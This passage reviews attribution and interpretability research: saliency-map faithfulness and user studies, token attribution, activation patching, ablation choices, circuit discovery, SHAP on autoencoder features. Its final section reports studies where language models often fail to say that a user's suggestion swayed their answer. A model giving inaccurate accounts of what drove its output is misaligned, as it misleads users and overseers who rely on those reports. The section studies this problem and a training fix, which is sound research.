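| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps carried some information about which network relied on the tag on hand X-rays, but almost none on dog images, where the gradient's maps matched the ideal better for the network that didn't rely on the tag. These results support Clark and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than their own accuracy figures do. The test of faithfulness is imperfect because a tag can shift a logit without changing the predicted class, but an engineer who saw these maps would raise many false alarms.

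Attributions can also miss shortcuts. If the engineer looks only at X-rays without the tag, the maps have no tag to highlight. All four methods also did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even on images that had it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to choose images that contain it and to explain the output for the class associated with that cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help detect cues the user doesn't know about.

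Attributions do better when the cue is large and the network depends on little else. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), a network learned to tell birds from dogs in pictures where every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. It classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. Most of the 15 methods gave maps that moderately matched an ideal map highlighting only the background, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70. Two methods based on noisy copies of the image scored below 0.1. All 15 scored 0.78 or higher against a second standard, but the researchers derived that standard partly from each method's own map of the background, which makes a match easier.

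The same methods were little help in detecting wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of mislabelled images with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. The maps were very similar, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99.

### What people learn from the maps

Even an accurate map is only useful if people draw the right conclusions from it. In an encouraging early test, the developers of LIME deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and found that people trusted it less after seeing the explanations. But Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that the bias was obvious and the classifier had only two classes.

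In one study, 64 people with technical backgrounds had to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw LRP maps of those examples. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14.

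The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants had maps, 84% of the features they mentioned were ones that a map can point to, such as legs and ears, compared with 55% when they didn't. The maps may have drawn attention away from contrast or lighting, which a heatmap can't easily show. Participants in all groups also overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right in 67% of cases, although it was right in only 43% of the ones they saw.

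People also find it hard to reject a defective model from a map. In the 2020 study with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds, though some participants still recommended the second model. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

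The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions. The median rating of a model with a planted shortcut was 4 in the control group and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. So the maps made people more doubtful of the model, but not enough to reject it. The only group with a median below 3 had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user specifies, such as the tag.

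*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that saliency maps helped people with machine-learning experience to choose between models or predict how a model would respond to changes, though the study was too small to detect slight improvements. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found benefits, but more found no effect, and it was not uncommon for maps to make people perform worse. The results varied widely with the task, the images and the people. A recurring problem was that maps led people to assume the model was right and to agree with it even when it was wrong.

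## Which counterfactual applies to the tokens and internal parts of a language model?

Most of the evidence on heatmaps comes from image classifiers, which take a fixed grid of pixels and return one prediction. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and generates its answer one token at a time, so anyone explaining it must decide again what to remove and which output to explain.

### Deleting, masking or replacing a word

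Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and we want to know how much "France" matters. Deleting the word leaves "The capital of is", which is ungrammatical and moves the last token one position earlier. Masking the word suits a model that learned to handle masks, like Steerling-8B, but most language models had no masks in their training text. Replacing the word with "Italy" gives a natural sentence, but the result depends on the difference between France and Italy.

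Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over all possible substitutes instead of picking one. Their score for token i of a prompt p, given the response r, is

A_i = log [ Pr(r | p) / Pr(r | p without the value of token i) ].

They compute the denominator by putting each vocabulary token in position i and averaging the resulting probabilities of the response, giving more weight to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. The weights come from the model itself. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so they use Bayes' rule to account for the tokens after position i.

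Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 after the original prompt and almost 0 after any other country, and "France" has a probability of 0.1 in its position given the other words. The denominator is then about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the score of "France" is about log(0.9/0.09) = log 10, or 2.3. Like other forms of conditional removal, this method gives a low score to a predictable word. For example, "of" scores close to 0, although deleting it would make the sentence ungrammatical.

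### One answer, many outputs

A language model makes 200 predictions to produce a 200-token answer. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that a generative model needs an attribution map for each token it produces, while a classifier needs only one per input.

Shilpika and colleagues avoid this by explaining the probability of the whole response. The log probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a prompt word's score is the sum of its effects on each token, and these effects can cancel. A word that makes one token four times as likely and another a quarter as likely gets a score of 0. Each token is also scored with the earlier tokens of the response left in place. If the response names Paris twice, the model can copy the second mention from the first, so "France" may get little credit for the second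 mention.

HETA explains one token at a time, but its score combines several comparisons. The score is a weighted sum of two quantities, multiplied by a measure of how attention carries information from the word to the output. The first quantity is the curvature of the output around the word's embedding, and the second is the change in the prediction when a mask replaces the word. Suppose two words have the same attention measure and both weights are 1. The first word has a curvature of 0 and a masking effect of 0.2, and the second has a curvature of 0.2 and a masking effect of 0. Their scores are equal, although masking changes the prediction only for the first.

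Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on paragraphs that join part of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They scored each method by the share of attribution on the marked words of the science passage minus the share on the story. HETA beat nine other methods, with scores between 4.25 and 5.10. The paper specifies that the shares add up to 1, so a method without negative scores can't exceed 1, and the figures must be on some other scale. A method also scores higher by agreeing with the annotators (in this case two other language models), so the test is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

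Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared methods with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that set embeddings to zero and track the probability of the correct next token. The table gives the result for keeping only the top-ranked tokens minus the result for removing them, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, so higher is better:

| Scores from | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
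|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The best-performing method starts from the output layer's vector for the correct token and carries it backward through the network. At some units it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, as LRP does. The gradient did about as badly as random numbers, which is unsurprising because it describes the effect of tiny changes, while the test removes whole words. Attention weights measure how much each position draws on each earlier token and involve no counterfactual, yet they beat Integrated Gradients on all three datasets. The test replaces words with zero vectors, which don't correspond to any real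 word, so the ranking might change with natural substitutes.

### Swapping the value of one component

Language models of this kind are transformers. Their attention heads move information between tokens, and their MLP blocks process the information at each position. Each component adds its result, or activation, to a running total that later components read.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. For example, a model should continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". In a second prompt, Anna gives the apple, so Mary and John fit equally well. The output is the "John" logit minus the "Mary" logit. To test an attention head, one stores its activation on the second prompt, runs the model on the first prompt with the stored activation in place, and records how far this difference falls.

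The second prompt is the reference, so the test picks out only components whose activation depends on who gave the apple. A component that detects that a name should come next does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

Every component needs its own run of the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) study models with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, which is manageable, but the same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons inside those blocks. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

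effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a,

where a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the second prompt, and f the output. It takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass. As Arora and colleagues note, this is gradient times input under another name, with the second prompt in place of zero.

It therefore fails in the same way when the output saturates. A common remedy, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points (five in Li and Subramani's experiments) on the line between the two prompts' embeddings. It still multiplies this average by the whole difference in activation. Arora and colleagues call this technically incorrect, because the embeddings change at a constant rate along the line but an internal activation may not. They found that the correct version gave very similar results in practice.

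### Disrupting a run and restoring one

Suppose two attention heads both copy "John" to the end of the prompt, and either copy is enough to produce the full margin of 1. If we patch either head alone with its value from the Anna prompt, the other still supplies the name and the margin stays at 1, so both heads score 0, as if neither did anything.

We can also start from the Anna prompt, where the margin is 0, and give one head its value from the original prompt. The margin rises to 1 whichever head we choose, so both heads now score 1. Disrupting a working run tests whether a component is necessary, and restoring a disrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Restoring each head separately would find both places where the model holds the name, but stopping the model from answering "John" would require disrupting both heads.

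Attribution patching gives the right answer in each case if the gradient comes from the run that the patch alters. The gradient is 0 on the original prompt, where the output has saturated, and 1 on the Anna prompt. Averaging the gradient along the line between them gives each head one half, as in model A, but this value matches neither test.

*Causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses restoration to search for the components that recall a fact. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". The researchers then add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely, and restore parts of the network to their original activations to see how much of the lost probability returns.

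Differences between these tests may help explain why methods find different circuits, the small sets of components that are supposed to carry out a task. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP, which takes its gradient on the altered prompt and so approximates restoration. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The direction of the patch can't be the only cause, because RelP also changes the backward pass.

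### What stands in for a missing component

Patching needs a well-matched second prompt, which many tasks don't have. Ablation uses a more general replacement for the component's value:

- Zero ablation sets it to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over the task's inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones, on average over the task.

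The last of these comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To see how the four differ, suppose a component's value a is 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the rest. One network outputs a. Another outputs (a − 3)², which is 1 either way, so it doesn't matter which of the two values the component takes. The average squared errors after ablation are:

| Network's output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
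|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (a − 3)² | 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the component look most important in the network where its value matters least, because 0 is far outside its usual range. The component also never takes its mean value, 3.

Li and Janson distinguish the damage a replacement does by deleting information about the input from the damage it can do by inserting false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion shows what the component contributed. They prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage over a mixture can't be lower than the damage from its best member.

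They then ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about Mary and John. They also replaced activations with those from matched prompts with different names. They consider this the best of the earlier methods when matched prompts exist.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
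|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resample | 18% | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage from zero, mean and resample ablation to spoofing. That follows if the aim is to remove information about the particular input. But a component can also matter by supplying the same value on every input. If its value is 5 on every prompt of a task, mean, resample and optimal ablation all leave it at 5 and show no effect, while zero ablation may show that the model fails without it. Optimal ablation is therefore better for finding which components respond to the names, and zero ablation is better for checking whether a component can be deleted from the network to save computation.

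The choice also affects causal tracing. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in a larger GPT-2 with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. Restoring groups of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so recovery was concentrated in fewer layers with the constant.

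Li and Subramani checked whether their conclusions depended on the kind of ablation. For each of six tasks and five models, they took the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples and set them to zero. With EAP-IG's circuits of heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With circuits of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Using the mean instead of zero changed these figures to 1.6 and 36.1, so the difference was still much larger for neurons. The correlation between the accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation was 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.86 for neurons. The check didn't include resample or optimal ablation. Zero and mean ablation can both cause spoofing, so agreement between them doesn't rule it out.

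### Learning which components to keep

Ablating one component at a time doesn't show which group would be enough together, and testing every group of n components takes 2ⁿ runs. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, learns a ranking instead. It gives every component a score, starting at 0, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each training step works as follows:

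1. Draw a budget k at random, between 1 and n − 1.
2. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that sum to k. Component i gets σ(s_i + c), where s_i is its score, σ is the sigmoid function, and c is whatever constant gives the right sum.
3. Run the model on a prompt with each component's value blended with its value on a matched second prompt. A mask value of 0.7 keeps 70% of what the component computes in this run.
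4. Adjust the scores so that the blended model favours the original prompt's answer more strongly over the second prompt's answer.

For example, scores of (2, 0, −2) give mask values of (0.71, 0.25, 0.04) for a budget of 1 and (0.96, 0.75, 0.29) for a budget of 2. Every mask value rises with the budget, so every larger circuit includes the components of the smaller ones. One round of training therefore produces circuits of all sizes. After a single step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are close to those of Integrated Gradients, with extra weight on the middle of the path and a shift that makes them average 0. Further training makes the scores depend on which other components the mask keeps.

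On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a version that scores the connections between components averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts of the model, replaces the rest with their values on a matched prompt, and measures the margin between the two answers. It scales the margin so that replacing everything scores 0 and the complete model scores 1, then averages over circuit sizes.

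A circuit that behaved exactly like the complete model would therefore score about 1. A circuit scores far above 1 when it keeps the parts that favour the answer and drops those that oppose it. Such a circuit is useful to find, but it doesn't match what the complete model computes. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the margin has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate the average. They add a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight.

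The two measures can rank methods differently. The next table shows results for single neurons of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on four tasks about subject–verb agreement:

| Method | Benchmark score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.6 to 1.9 | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 5.1 to 7.7 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, trained mostly on small budgets | 3.8 to 5.7 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

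The benchmark and the training also use the same kind of intervention, replacing components with their values on a matched prompt, and both reward a large margin. The interventions differ only in that training blends the values while the benchmark switches them completely. The benchmark uses new prompts, so the result isn't memorisation. But it favours a method trained for this replacement, and a high score doesn't by itself show that the same components would matter under zero or mean ablation.

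Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to their method, because the theorem concerns scores that are complete and linear. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the masks unchanged, so the scores have no fixed total and can't be complete. To argue that the method isn't linear, they consider a model with a single component. Its mask value has to equal the budget whatever its score is, so training never moves the score from 0. If the method were linear, every component of a model that adds up its components would also have to score 0.

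Both points are correct, but the theorem wouldn't apply to random scores either. Their other argument, that the method optimises the user's own task, is stronger. Here the task is to preserve an answer when matched values replace the other components, and the training supports the ranking for that task. The training doesn't show what would happen if one activation rose slightly. Because the method learns one set of scores for a whole collection of prompts, it also doesn't explain any single answer.

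### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers also attribute outputs to directions extracted from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, drawn from a large set. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP scores for these features predict the effect of changing the features.

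They used GPT-2 small and sentences from film reviews. First they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the features whether a review is positive, and computed SHAP scores for the probe's output. Then they steered the language model by raising one feature at a time at the last token, and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful". The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these changes across 116 features, for both a linear probe and a small neural network:

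| Scores from | Linear probe: size | Linear probe: direction | Neural probe: size | Neural probe: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Probe's weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.01 | – |

The attribution scores agreed modestly with steering on which features have large effects, but none of their correlations with the direction of those effects was statistically significant. With the neural probe, the attribution methods agreed much better with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with steering, so their agreement was a poor guide to the effects of steering.

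Part of the trouble is that the SHAP scores explain the probe's output, while steering changes the language model's own logits. A probe can rely on a feature that the model doesn't use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

Averaging SHAP scores over sentences probably also hides the direction of a feature's effect. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the linear probe, and its activation is 1 in a tenth of the sentences and 0 in the others. Its SHAP scores, the weight times the distance from the average activation, are 1.8 and −0.2, and they average exactly 0 over all sentences. In the experiment, the average activation came from 100 other sentences, so the averaged scores would differ slightly from 0, with signs that depend largely on chance. The weight keeps its sign, and it was the only score that clearly correlated with direction. For individual sentences, SHAP's agreement with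 the direction of ablation effects was only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one among active features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should change the sentiment. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the attribution scores were fairly good at identifying which features had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52. This is probably because most features are inactive in most sentences, so a feature that has just switched off is close to its reference value and gets a small attribution score, as the blackbird's dark feathers do with a black reference.

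### Training a model to report what it used

Chatbot users rarely see attribution scores, but they could ask the model which information its answer relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such reports are accurate and whether training can improve them.

They define "used" by what happens when the suggestion is removed. Suppose a user asks a question and suggests an answer. If the model gives a different answer, the suggestion was not influential. If the model gives the suggested answer, the researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model gives that answer at most once, and as not influential if it does so at least three times. They don't score the case if it does so exactly twice.

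Nine of eleven leading models named the suggestion in 1% to 31% of the cases where it was influential. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of influential cases, but also in 65% of non-influential ones. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. The average of each model's accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy on non-influential ones was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would give 0.50.

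The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses and rewrites only a final line that states what the answer relied on, so that the line matches the result of the removal test. Four open models scored between 0.49 and 0.80 before fine-tuning on these corrected responses and between 0.85 and 0.90 after it. Shuffling the corrected lines among the examples left the tested model at chance, so the gain came from the removal results and not from practice with the format. Another group had proposed training models to acknowledge such influences in their reasoning. In Zhou and colleagues' version of this, the score was 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part the user reads.

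The training partly carried over to kinds of information it had not included, such as claims of expertise. But a model trained only on user suggestions became less accurate about other sources, such as retrieved passages.

Zhou and colleagues state that their definition measures dependence, not what happens inside the model. If a suggestion only confirms an answer that the model would have given anyway, it counts as non-influential, even if the model's internal computation drew on it heavily. The definition can also miss the influence of redundant sources, just as disrupting one attention head at a time can miss the influence of redundant heads. Suppose two retrieved passages give the same wrong date, which the model would not have produced without them. Removing either passage leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and neither passage counts as influential. The correct final line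 would then be "none", although the date came entirely from the passages. In the study's own tests with several sources, the sources supported conflicting answers. Detecting the influence of two passages that agree would require removing both at once.
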